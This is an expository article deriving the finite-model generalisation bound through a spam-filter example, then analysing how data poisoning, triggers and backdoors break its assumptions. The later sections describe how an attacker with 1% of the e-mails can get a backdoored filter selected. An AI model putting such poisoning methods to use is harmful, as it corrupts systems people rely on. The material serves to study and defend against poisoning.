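# Error bounds for a finite set of models, and what poisoned training data does to them

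## The error bound for a finite set of models

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases it learned from. The simplest such bound applies to a finite list of candidate models. It combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how likely an average of independent quantities is to fall far from its expected value. Under the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Together they show that all the models on the list probably have true error rates close to their training error rates, provided that there are enough training examples and that these are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will later be judged.

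That proviso has become a practical worry. Developers gather training data from places where strangers can write, such as web pages, public code repositories and the mail that users report as junk, and a stranger with a motive can plant examples there. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Poisoned examples are not independent draws from the ordinary distribution, so the theorem no longer applies as it stands, and people disagree about how much of it still holds. Much of the disagreement is about which error the bound limits, and on which inputs, so the derivation below is step by step, with numerical examples.

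### Risk and empirical error

Suppose a company wants a spam filter. Its engineers have written down K = 1,000 candidate filters, such as different combinations of keyword lists and thresholds, and its staff have labeled n = 10,000 e-mails by hand as "spam" or "legitimate". An example is one e-mail together with its label. A model is a rule that assigns a label to an e-mail, and the model set is the list of 1,000 candidate filters. The engineers finished this list before they saw any of the 10,000 e-mails, which the proof requires.

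A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a model did on one example. For the filter, the obvious choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A company that minds losing real mail more than seeing junk could assign a loss of 1 to blocking real mail and 0.2 to letting junk through. The mathematics would be the same, because it only requires the loss to stay within a fixed range.

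The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh example from a stated distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the probability that the filter mislabels the next e-mail. The empirical error is the fraction of the n training examples that the model gets wrong. The company can compute the empirical error of every filter on its list, but it cannot compute any filter's risk, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of e-mail. It can only estimate the risk from the empirical error. *A framework for supervised learning* (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024) sets the problem up this way. For a single filter that the engineers fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, because the expected loss on each e-mail is the risk, and the average of 10,000 such losses has the same expected value.

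The natural way to use these estimates is to pick the filter with the lowest empirical error. Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimisation. Whether it is sensible depends on how far off the estimates can be, especially the estimate for the chosen filter.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Start with one fixed filter. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be its losses on the n e-mails. They are independent, each lies between 0 and 1, and each has expected value r, the filter's risk. Write Z̄ for their average, which is the empirical error. Hoeffding's inequality is then

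P(r − Z̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The probability that the risk exceeds the empirical error by ε or more shrinks exponentially in n. The same bound holds for the probability that the risk falls below the empirical error by ε or more, and a bound covering both directions is twice as large. (MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general version, in which each quantity may have its own range.) With 10,000 e-mails and ε = 0.02, the one-sided bound is e^(−8), or about one in 3,000.

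The proof begins with Markov's inequality: a quantity X that is never negative reaches a level t with probability at most E[X]/t. If more than a tenth of households earned at least ten times the average income, those households alone would push the average above itself. Markov's inequality is crude when one applies it to a sum directly. The trick is to apply it to an exponential of the sum. Let S be the total of the differences r − Zᵢ over all n e-mails, and pick any λ > 0. Then S ≥ nε exactly when e^(λS) ≥ e^(λnε), and so

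P(S ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λS)].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the losses are independent, the expected value of that product is the product of the n expected values, one for each e-mail. This is the only step that uses independence.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the one remaining factor, E[e^(λ(r − Z))], by e^(λ²/8). As a function of the loss z, the curve e^(−λz) bends upwards, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Among all losses with expected value r, the factor is therefore largest for a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. For that loss, the logarithm of the factor, as a function of λ, starts at zero with zero slope. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is then at most λ²/8.

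Multiplying the n factors gives e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). Since λ was arbitrary, we can choose λ = 4ε, which minimizes the exponent. The exponent is then −2nε², which completes the proof.

The right-hand side does not depend on the risk r or any other feature of the e-mail distribution, so the company can use the inequality while knowing almost nothing about its mail. The inequality also holds for every n, whereas the law of large numbers describes only what happens as n goes to infinity and so gives no bound for a sample of 10,000 e-mails. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), no one improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted certain missing factors.

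It is often more convenient to fix the probability of failure and solve for the gap. If we set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fixed filter has risk below its empirical error plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, that gap is 0.012.

### Why the winner needs a separate argument

The company wants to use the filter that did best on the e-mails, not one it picked before looking at them. The inequality above is invalid for a filter chosen this way, as Chan (2020) points out in *Generalization Bound*. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, uses coins to explain the problem. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the probability of ten heads is 1/1024, about 0.1%. If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the probability that at least one comes up heads every time is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or 62.4% (Abu-Mostafa gives about 63%). A coin that does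 so is no different from the others, but someone who kept only the coin with the best record, and analysed that record as if there had only ever been one coin, would conclude that it was special.

The same thing happens with filters. Suppose all 1,000 labelled each e-mail at random, so that each had a risk of 0.5. On 10,000 e-mails the empirical error of such a filter has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the lowest of the 1,000 errors is typically a little more than three standard deviations below the mean, at around 48.4%. Empirical risk minimisation would pick the filter with that error, which would seem better than chance but isn't. Its empirical error would fall below its risk by more than the single-filter gap of 0.012 well over 99% of the time, although this was supposed to happen at most 5% of the time.

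The choice of winner depends on all 10,000 e-mails, which is a problem for the proof. The winner's losses are no longer independent draws with expected value r, because the company chose that filter partly for its luck on these e-mails.

Vapnik (2006), in *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Pattern Recognition*, describes an extreme version of this, a device that stores the training sample, repeats the stored label whenever it meets one of those examples again, and assigns everything else to the first class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, build the same rule for predicting which papayas taste good, in a setting where half of all papayas do. The rule's empirical error is zero and its risk is one half. The spam version would memorise 10,000 e-mails and let all others through. The bounds discussed here do not protect against such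 a filter, and they do not need to, because nobody could have put it on the list before seeing the e-mails.

### Adding the union bound

We can avoid this problem by requiring the estimates to be accurate for all 1,000 filters at once, which is a stronger condition than accuracy for the winner alone. If this condition holds, the winner's estimate is accurate, whichever filter wins.

For each filter k on the list, let Bₖ be the bad event that its risk exceeds its empirical error by ε or more. The engineers fixed filter k in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it and P(Bₖ) ≤ e^(−2nε²). If the winner's risk exceeds its empirical error by ε or more, then at least one of the events B₁, …, B_K has happened. The union bound states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. (Adding the probabilities counts any overlap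 more than once, so the sum can only come out too large.) Therefore

P(at least one Bₖ happens) ≤ P(B₁) + … + P(B_K) ≤ K · e^(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and take logarithms: 2nε² = ln K + ln(1/δ). Solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

risk ≤ empirical error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The union bound holds even when the K events are dependent, as they are here. The company scores all the filters on the same 10,000 e-mails, so an unrepresentative sample will distort the measured error rates of many filters at once.

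The probability δ refers to the random draw of the training sample, and the filters are fixed. Suppose a hundred companies each collect their own 10,000 e-mails from the same distribution and score the same 1,000 filters. With δ = 0.05, we should expect at least 95 of them to have a sample on which all 1,000 filters obey the bound. The other companies cannot tell from their own samples that the bound has failed. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why a guarantee of this type needs both numbers. It needs the gap ε because a finite sample can miss rare cases, and it needs δ because a random sample can, by chance, look nothing like the distribution it came from.

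### The numbers, and why K enters through its logarithm

For the running example, ln K is 6.91 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000495, and the square root of that is about 0.022. So if the winning filter misclassifies 3% of the training e-mails, the company can be 95% confident that its risk is below about 5.2%. The company would need about 49,500 e-mails, roughly five times as many, to reduce the gap to 0.01, because the gap is proportional to 1/√n.

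Going from one filter to a thousand widened the gap from 0.012 to 0.022, which seems a small price for a thousandfold increase in choice. The explanation is that the two factors in K · e^(−2nε²) are badly mismatched. The number of models multiplies the probability of failure, while a little more data, or a slightly larger ε, cuts that probability exponentially. At a gap of 0.022, each doubling of the model set costs about 700 more e-mails, whether the doubling is from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a billion to two billion. With δ at 0.05 throughout:

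| Models in the set (K) | Gap with 10,000 e-mails | E-mails needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 49,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 84,100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.034 | 118,600 |

Lowering the failure probability δ also widens the gap very little, for the same reason. If the company required a δ of one in a million instead of one in twenty, the gap for its 1,000 filters would grow only to 0.032.

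One can also read ln K as the length of a model's description. If b bits are enough to write down any model in the set, then K is at most 2^b and ln K is at most 0.69b. The bound therefore gets looser as b grows, and it is useful when n is large compared with b. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the theorem covers even the set of all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits, because that set is finite. With 10,000 e-mails, though, the gap for that set would be about 186. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Neural networks have the same problem because they belong to sets of comparable size.

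In the example of 1,000 random guessers, the chance that any of them has a measured error at least 0.022 below its risk is about 0.4%, and the bound allows 5%. The bound is fairly tight here because random guessers err independently. Real model sets contain many near-duplicates. Two filters that differ in one rare keyword agree on almost every e-mail, so their bad events nearly coincide, but the union bound still counts them twice. Chan uses this overlap to explain why K can greatly overstate the effective size of a set.

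### A sharper bound for a model with no training errors

If the winning filter gets every one of the 10,000 e-mails right, a better bound is available, and its derivation does not even need Hoeffding's inequality. Consider a filter whose risk is greater than some number ε. It labels a single random e-mail correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and it labels n independent e-mails correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such bad filter on the list gets through the whole sample without a mistake is at most K · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model with zero empirical error satisfies

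risk ≤ (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n.

This bound has no square root and no factor of 2. In the running example it is 9.9/10,000, or about 0.001, which is more than twenty times smaller than the general bound of 0.022. To guarantee a risk below 0.01, a company with a flawless filter needs about 990 e-mails, while the general bound requires 49,500.

Vapnik traces the difference to variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, which is a filter with a risk near one half, whose empirical error fluctuates most from sample to sample. A filter with a risk of 0.001 fluctuates very little. It makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 e-mails, and a run of none at all is a rare event. Most real filters fall somewhere between these extremes, and Vapnik proves a bound for them too. Write A for ln K + ln(1/δ) and v for the empirical error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set has

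risk ≤ v + (A/n) · (1 + √(1 + 2vn/A)).

By this formula, a filter that gets 1% of the training e-mails wrong has a risk of at most about 1.6%, compared with 3.2% from the general bound. At zero empirical error, the formula gives only twice the special bound for flawless models. The general bound is therefore quite pessimistic for accurate models. It is still the standard one to quote because it is simple and applies to all models in the same way.

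### How close the chosen model comes to the best one

So far the bound compares a filter's risk with its own empirical error. The company may also want to know whether some other filter on the list would have served it better. This requires estimates that are accurate in both directions, because a good filter might have looked bad by ill luck and lost the contest. There are now 2K bad events, two for each filter, and the gap becomes

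ε = √((ln(2K) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

which is 0.023 in the running example. Suppose that the sample is one of the good ones, on which all 1,000 estimates are within ε of the truth. Let g be the filter with the lowest empirical error and g* the filter with the lowest risk. Then

risk of g ≤ empirical error of g + ε ≤ empirical error of g* + ε ≤ risk of g* + 2ε.

The outer steps hold because the estimates are accurate, and the middle step holds because no filter, including g*, had a lower empirical error than g. So with probability at least 95%, the company chooses a filter whose risk is within 0.046 of the best filter's, even though it never learns which filter is best. Bloch and colleagues call the difference between these two risks the excess risk, and they caution that the best filter on the list may itself be poor. If its risk is 0.3, empirical risk minimisation guarantees only a risk of at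 most about 0.35. Every application of the bound involves a trade-off, because a longer list might contain a better filter but also increases K and so widens the gap.

### Where the result comes from

Hoeffding's paper was about probability theory, not machines that learn. Vapnik and Chervonenkis made the connection to learning in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular research subject in the 1960s. They drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They studied how to go from one event whose frequency approaches its probability to a whole class of events that do so together, as the union bound does for a finite class. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) describes the 1968 note as the true beginning of statistical learning theory and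 observes that it already mentions learning algorithms as the motive. Vapnik later wrote that the two finite-set theorems are deeper than they look, and that the theory that followed essentially extends them to infinitely many decision rules.

In computer science, Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined a class of concepts as learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, produce a rule that is almost always right, and can do so in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The first half of that definition gave the field the phrase "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and the finite-set bound is its standard illustration. The second half, the limit on steps, is a separate and severe requirement. Scoring 1,000 filters on 10,000 e-mails takes ten million evaluations, which is trivial for a computer. Scoring every rule that 1,000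 bits can describe is infeasible, even though ln K for that set is only about 693 and the statistical gap with 10,000 e-mails would be a tolerable 0.19. The bound covers only the statistical side of learning and assumes that someone has found the model.

For an infinite set of models, ln K is useless, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces it. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If it is a finite number d, the set can label n points in at most n^d + 1 different ways. Karlin (2017) shows in *Algorithms and Uncertainty* that a count of labellings can therefore replace the count of models, and the gap still shrinks to zero as n grows.

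### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to influence what the model learns. In the running example, the attacker controls m = 100 of the 10,000 e-mails, so the poisoned share η = m/n is 1%. Some attackers just want the filter to work badly. Others have a narrower aim and plant a trigger, which is a pattern they choose, such as an odd phrase in the footer of a message. Any e-mail that contains the phrase is a triggered input.

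A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs and behaves normally on all others. A filter with a backdoor might sort ordinary mail as well as any other filter in the set but still deliver every advertisement that contains the phrase. In the running example, this can happen only if at least one of the 1,000 filters can react to the phrase and the 100 poisoned e-mails lead training to select that filter. The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For example, if the attacker sends 200 triggered spam messages and the filter passes 190 of them as legitimate, the rate is 95%.

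## What the bound assumes about training data, and what poisoning changes

The guarantee for the spam filter depends on four assumptions. The training e-mails must be drawn independently and from the same distribution as the mail on which the company will judge the filter. The loss on any one e-mail must lie within a fixed range. The engineers must have chosen the full set of models before anyone looked at the data. The proof uses each assumption in a different step, so we can work out what remains of the guarantee when an attacker breaks one of them.

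### Where the proof uses each premise

Independence lets the proof of Hoeffding's inequality split the expected value of a product into n factors, one for each e-mail, which makes the probability of failure shrink exponentially with n. Suppose the 10,000 e-mails were 1,000 different messages in ten copies each, as might happen when the same advertisements reach many mailboxes. The empirical error would be an average of only 1,000 independent losses. The correct gap would be 0.070, but the formula with n = 10,000 would still give 0.022.

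The proof uses the assumption of a common distribution when it sets the expected loss on every training e-mail equal to r, the filter's risk. If the e-mails are independent but come from different distributions, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, with the average of the n expected losses in place of r. A company whose mail changed over the year would therefore get a valid bound for the year's average mail, which may not resemble next month's. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

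The proof of Hoeffding's lemma needs limits on the loss because it uses a straight line between the two ends of the loss's range that lies above an exponential curve. If losses ran from 0 to B, the bound on the gap would be B times as large, and if they had no upper limit, the proof would give no bound. An attacker cannot break this premise, since the company chooses the loss. The premise even limits the attacker a little, because with a loss of 0 or 1, changing one e-mail moves a filter's empirical error by at most 1/10,000.

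The union bound adds up K probabilities, each of which is small only because the engineers chose the corresponding filter without regard to the sample. Suppose they instead built their keyword lists from the most common phrases in the training mail. An attacker who repeated an odd phrase in 100 e-mails could then get a filter that reacts to that phrase onto the list. The engineers could repair the proof by letting K count every filter that any sample could have led them to write. If that came to a million filters, the gap would be 0.029. The proof would then be valid, but the attacker's filter would still be on the list.

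### Representativeness is a conclusion

The bound assumes random sampling, not that the training sample represents all possible e-mail. The theorem proves that a random sample is, with high probability, ε-representative, meaning that every model in the set has an empirical error within ε of its risk. This is the textbook definition, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) adopts. For the 1,000 filters, a random sample of 10,000 e-mails is 0.023-representative with probability at least 95%.

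Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* that Hoeffding's inequality assumes the observations are sampled from a space, but not that they represent the space perfectly. They need this caveat because they later treat triggered training examples as a random sample of all triggered inputs.

Being ε-representative also requires less than the everyday word "representative" suggests, because it concerns only the error rates of the 1,000 filters. Suppose one e-mail in 10,000 is in Finnish. A random sample of 10,000 then has about a 37% chance of containing no Finnish, and nobody could learn from such a sample how the filters treat Finnish mail. But Finnish mail contributes at most 0.0001 to any filter's risk, so leaving it out hardly affects the comparison between risk and empirical error. The bound therefore doesn't require the 10,000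 e-mails to cover everything people write.

The theorem requires random sampling, and careful selection cannot replace it. An editor might assemble 10,000 e-mails with exactly the right proportions of invoices, newsletters and fraud. The collection could well be ε-representative, perhaps more so than most random samples, but the theorem gives no probability for this because the e-mails were not drawn at random.

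The bound's allowance for unlucky samples, δ, does not cover poisoned ones, because δ limits only how often unlucky samples turn up under honest sampling. An attacker may want a sample that would almost never turn up that way. For example, if an odd phrase occurs in one ordinary e-mail in a million, the probability that a random sample of 10,000 contains it 100 times is below 10⁻³⁵⁰, but an attacker who can submit 100 e-mails can produce such a sample at will.

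The 95% is also easy to misread because, as Sterkenburg points out, guarantees of this kind describe what to expect before the sampling. Strictly, they imply nothing about the selected model except that a reliable procedure selected it. A company that already has its 10,000 e-mails knows that its collection method would usually yield a representative sample, if the premises about that method are true.

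### How an attacker breaks the premises

The simplest attack is to inject examples from another source. The attacker writes 100 e-mails, chooses their labels and adds them to 9,900 ordinary ones. If the attacker wrote them without seeing the ordinary e-mails, the examples are still independent, because a fixed e-mail counts as an independent draw from a distribution with only one possible outcome. But the examples no longer share a common distribution. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for differing distributions, which implies that a filter's empirical error is still probably close to its expected value. That value is now 0.99r + 0.01q, where r is the filter's risk on clean mail and q is the fraction of the attacker's e-mails that it gets wrong.

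An attacker who sees the sample before changing it can do more. In this setting, which learning theorists call nasty noise, the attacker looks at all n clean examples and then alters a fraction η of them. Take a filter with a risk of 3%, which makes about 300 mistakes on 10,000 clean e-mails. The attacker can replace 100 of the e-mails it gets wrong with e-mails it gets right, which lowers its empirical error to 2%. If the attacker had written the same 100 e-mails without seeing the sample, they would have replaced 100 e-mails at random, including about three of the mistakes, and the empirical error would have fallen only to 2.97%. The results differ because the examples are no longer independent. Whether a given e-mail stays in the sample now depends on the other 9,999 and on how the filters classify them, so the expected value of the product no longer splits into factors.

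Some attackers care about a single e-mail, such as a competitor's bid they want the filter to block. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. In their model, nature draws the training sample and one test example independently, and the attacker sees both before altering up to a fraction η of the training sample. The learner succeeds only if the resulting model labels the test example correctly. Chornomaz and colleagues observe that the attack breaks the independence between training data and test example that classical models of learning assume.

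That assumption is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of risk. Risk concerns a fresh e-mail, meaning one that played no part in the choice of filter. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 filters would block the competitor's bid and that some of these are nearly as accurate as the most accurate filter. The attacker can use the 100 poisoned e-mails to make one of them rank first. Its risk on clean mail may be only 3%, and the bound on that risk may still hold, but the filter will block the bid.

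### When poisoned data are still independent draws

Under one form of poisoning, all the sampling assumptions still hold, but for a different distribution. Suppose the attacker chooses a distribution Q in advance, and each of the 10,000 e-mails is drawn independently, from Q with probability η and from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − η. The training e-mails are then independent draws from the same mixture of D and Q. With η = 0.01, about 100 of them will be poisoned, give or take ten or twenty.

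The derivation now goes through without a single change. With probability at least 95%, every filter on the list satisfies

(1 − η) · (risk on D) + η · (risk on Q) ≤ empirical error + 0.022.

The left-hand side is the filter's risk on the mixture. Poisoning does not weaken this inequality, because the proof requires training and future examples to carry labels from the same distribution, but does not require those labels to be correct. The mixture's distribution already includes the false labels.

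A comparison of two filters shows how useful the inequality is. They treat ordinary mail identically, but one has a backdoor that passes any message containing the attacker's phrase. The poisoned e-mails are advertisements that contain the phrase and are labeled "legitimate".

| Filter | Error on clean mail | Error on poisoned mail | Error on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the backdoor | 3% | 100% | 3.97% |
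| With the backdoor | 3% | 0% | 2.97% |

The filter with the backdoor does better on the mixture by one percentage point. If empirical risk minimisation selects it, the procedure has worked as the theorem describes, but the company never wanted a filter that does well on the mixture.

The mixture is a special case of malicious noise, a model in which the attacker gets to replace each training example with probability η. In general, the attacker may choose each replacement based on the other examples, and then the draws are not independent. The mixture applies only when the attacker draws every replacement from one fixed distribution.

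This explains an apparent conflict with *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which states that bounds for clean data cannot apply to poisoned training sets because these are not independent draws from a common distribution. The paper studies attacks that add a trigger to some training images with a particular label, without changing the label. In the attack it proposes, the trigger depends on a network trained on the clean training set. Each poisoned image therefore depends on the whole clean set, so the poisoned set can't be treated as independent draws from a fixed mixture. The mixture is also the wrong distribution for the paper's purpose, which is to bound the error on clean images.

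Their repair is to apply the classical bound to a subset of untouched examples in the poisoned training set that are still independent draws from the clean distribution. The proof only requires that this subset exists, so nobody needs to identify it. For a network of fixed size, the error on clean data is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Here α is the poisoned share of the examples with the attacker's chosen label. For small α the factor is a little over 4, so a network that fits its poisoned training set almost perfectly must also do well on clean data when n is large.

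Independence among the training examples may do little to protect a learner if the attacker knows the test case. Chornomaz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who must predict one coin toss after seeing n others. The attacker sees the toss to be predicted, shifts the coin's bias by at most η, and shows the learner n independent tosses of the altered coin. Suppose the coin is fair, the toss came up heads, and the attacker lowers the probability of heads to 0.49. A learner who sees 10,000 tosses and predicts the more common side will wrongly predict tails about 98% of the time. If the toss came up tails, the attacker raises the probability to 0.51, and the learner is wrong just as often. In both cases the training tosses are independent, and the observed frequency of heads accurately estimates the altered coin's bias.

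### Why a held-out test set has the same fault

Practitioners rarely rely on the bound alone. They set aside some labelled examples as a test set, use the rest to choose a model, and measure its error on the test set. The test examples played no part in choosing the model, so the single-model gap applies. With 10,000 test e-mails, the gap is 0.012 however many filters were compared.

This is a better estimate, but only of the error on the distribution that the test e-mails come from. If they come from the same source as the training e-mails, about 100 of them are the attacker's. The filter without the backdoor will label those 100 correctly, but the test will count them as mistakes. Its measured error will be about 3.97%, compared with about 2.97% for the filter with the backdoor, so choosing by test error would still select the backdoored filter. A random split gives the training and test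 data about the same composition, so close agreement between the two error rates shows that the filter has not overfitted, but not that either rate is close to the error on clean mail.

Shuffling has a similar effect. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker premise than independent draws from one distribution. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. In Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), Glenn Shafer reports that the data sets on which machine learning researchers compare their methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers routinely shuffle the observations before applying methods that assume it. Shuffling makes the first half of the file resemble the second half, but it cannot make the file resemble the company's future mail, which was never in it.

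### The sampling assumption and the problem of induction

The bound is a conditional statement that if the e-mails are independent draws from the distribution that matters, the empirical errors are probably close to the risks. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes statistical inference in general this way, as induction whose guarantees are deduced from a model's probabilistic assumptions. We can't deduce these assumptions from the data, because any list of 10,000 e-mails could have come from independent draws, for instance from a distribution that gives every e-mail on the list an equal chance. A statistical test may make the assumptions look unlikely, but passing the test does not establish them. Neither does a filter's good record in earlier months, because predicting next month's performance from that record requires the same assumptions.

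David Hume's problem of induction asks what could justify any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni took it up in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the subject of the Abstracta symposium to which Shafer contributed. They propose to judge an inductive method by its reliability, meaning the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct, and they argue that learning theory shows how much one can prove about this in advance. Their main example is the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, which holds whatever the background distribution is. They acknowledge that it assumes both the data and new cases are drawn at random from that distribution.

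Shafer asks whether many applications satisfy that assumption, and recalls a 1703 exchange of letters in which Jacob Bernoulli explained to Leibniz how past cases could reveal probabilities. If, in pairs of one young and one old person, the young person outlived the old one 1,000 times and died first 500 times, one could conclude that the young person was twice as likely to outlive the old one as to die first. Leibniz replied that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of observed deaths limits what nature may do later. Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, adds that anyone who assumes the kind of stable regularity the theory needs has already assumed that nature is in some way uniform.

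In their reply, Harman and Kulkarni concede that they never meant the theory as a complete account of induction, and say they value it because it allows proofs. They maintain that the assumption is reasonable in some real cases, such as a post office machine that learns to read handwritten zip codes, and that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly. This defence partly covers poisoning, since a 1% share of poisoned e-mails changes the distribution only slightly and has little effect on a filter's expected loss. But an attacker, unlike diseases or handwriting, changes the data in order to defeat a particular predictor. The attacker can concentrate the whole change on the inputs where it does the most damage, and the argument from slow change does not cover that case.

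Kim and Kang (2026) are much harsher in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, calling guarantees of this type epistemically circular. They argue that no finite record implies that the data are independent draws from one distribution, so a proof can only assume this as an axiom. The proof then holds whatever the record contains, and in their view an argument that reaches the same conclusion on any evidence gives no assurance about the world.

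Their formal result is narrower. It concerns learners that estimate a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, where no single outcome shows whether the forecast was right. The spam filter predicts labels, and the company can count its mistakes, so evidence does affect the finite-set bound through the empirical error. The complaint about the axiom still has some force because the bound's other term, the gap of 0.022, depends only on K, n and δ, and is the same for an honest sample and a poisoned one.

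*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) replaces independence and a distribution that stays the same over time with a weaker assumption, that learning is possible in the situation at hand. The justification is that anyone who sets out to learn is already committed to this assumption. In some settings, a single learning rule succeeds wherever success is possible, but some rules that work for independent draws do not succeed this widely. The user must still assume that the situation is learnable, and a favourable situation can be difficult to recognise. Zhao argues in *A Statistical Learning Approach to a Problem of Induction* that there is no general way to compute whether one is in a situation where Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem for infinite model sets serves its purpose.

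Sterkenburg accepts that no learning method has an absolute justification but thinks a relative one is still worth having. His argument is mainly about the model set, since the theory cannot show that the set contains a good model. He adds, as a separate qualification, that the user must settle whether real data match random sampling before the mathematics applies. In support he cites a pragmatist tradition in which inquirers start from beliefs that nobody actively doubts and ask how to improve them. According to the account he cites, Charles Peirce held that merely writing down a question that challenges an assumption does not create the kind of doubt that calls for an inquiry.

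By that standard, a company that samples at random from an archive only its own staff can write to may reasonably use the bound, even though it has no answer to Hume. A company that trains on mail submitted by strangers has a real ground for doubt, because it knows that some people have both the motive and the means to interfere. The bound cannot remove that doubt, but evidence about how the e-mails got into the data set could, especially evidence about who could add them and who labeled them.

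## The view that poisoning costs accuracy in proportion to its share

A company that trains on e-mails from strangers may not need to know that those e-mails are honest. If it knows that strangers wrote at most 1% of the training e-mails, it can calculate the most harm those e-mails could do and add that to the error bound. On this view, poisoning reduces accuracy much as a smaller sample does, and the reduction is about as large as the poisoned share. Kearns and Li (1993) expressed the hope behind this view in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which is that the learner can compensate for errors of any kind if someone can reliably keep the error rate small.

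The case for this view is strong because its guarantees rest on few assumptions. They hold even if the attacker can write anything and has unlimited computing power, and the company doesn't need to find out which e-mails are poisoned.

### Two models of the attacker

Valiant introduced malicious noise in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), a year after he defined learnability. The attacker in this model knows the correct rule, the clean distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state, but can replace only a random selection of the training examples, each chosen with probability η. Kearns and Li had in mind faulty teachers and unreliable transmission lines as well as attackers. They chose a worst-case model because real errors can corrupt data in unpredictable ways.

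In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) also let the attacker choose which examples to corrupt. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and then replaces a fraction η of it.

Both situations can arise with spam filters. Malicious noise covers a stranger who sends 100 messages to the company's junk-reporting address. The stranger cannot delete anyone else's mail, so the other 9,900 e-mails are still a random sample of clean mail. Nasty noise covers an intruder who can edit the archive, and who can therefore also remove the e-mails that would have exposed a bad filter.

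In both models the learner's goal is a low clean error. Kearns and Li stress that they do not ask the learner to "fit the noise", meaning to predict well on the tainted source. The inequality for mixtures in the previous section limits the error on that source, which combines clean and poisoned mail, so it does not answer the question here.

### Adding η to the bound

Consider the 10,000 clean e-mails as they were before the attacker touched them. The original theorem applies to them in full: with probability at least 95%, every filter's clean error is at most its error on those e-mails plus 0.022. The company never sees this clean sample. It sees an altered one, but the two differ in at most 100 places, and each alteration changes a filter's count of mistakes by at most one. A filter's observed error is therefore within 100/10,000 = η of its error on the clean sample, and so

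clean error ≤ observed error + η + ε.

A filter that gets 3% of the poisoned sample wrong has a clean error of at most 3% + 1% + 2.2% = 6.2%. This bound holds even if the attacker studies the sample and all 1,000 filters before choosing what to alter, because the 95% refers only to the original clean draw, and adding η is arithmetic that holds for every possible alteration.

The bound needs the extra term η because an attacker who sees the sample can lower a filter's observed error by the full η. Unlike ε, which measures the ordinary uncertainty of sampling, η does not shrink as the data set grows if the attacker's share stays the same. In the running example, η is less than half of ε. With a million e-mails, ε would shrink to 0.0022, but η would still be 0.01 if the attacker still controlled 1% of them, so η would be the main term.

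### What the winning filter can lose

Empirical risk minimisation picks the filter with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned sample. Suppose that one filter on the list is perfect on clean mail. Under nasty noise it makes at most 100 mistakes on the poisoned sample, all on altered e-mails, so the chosen filter also makes at most 100. On the original clean sample, the chosen filter could make up to 100 mistakes on the e-mails that the attacker left unchanged and up to 100 more on those the attacker removed, which gives an error rate of at most 200 in 10,000, or 2η.

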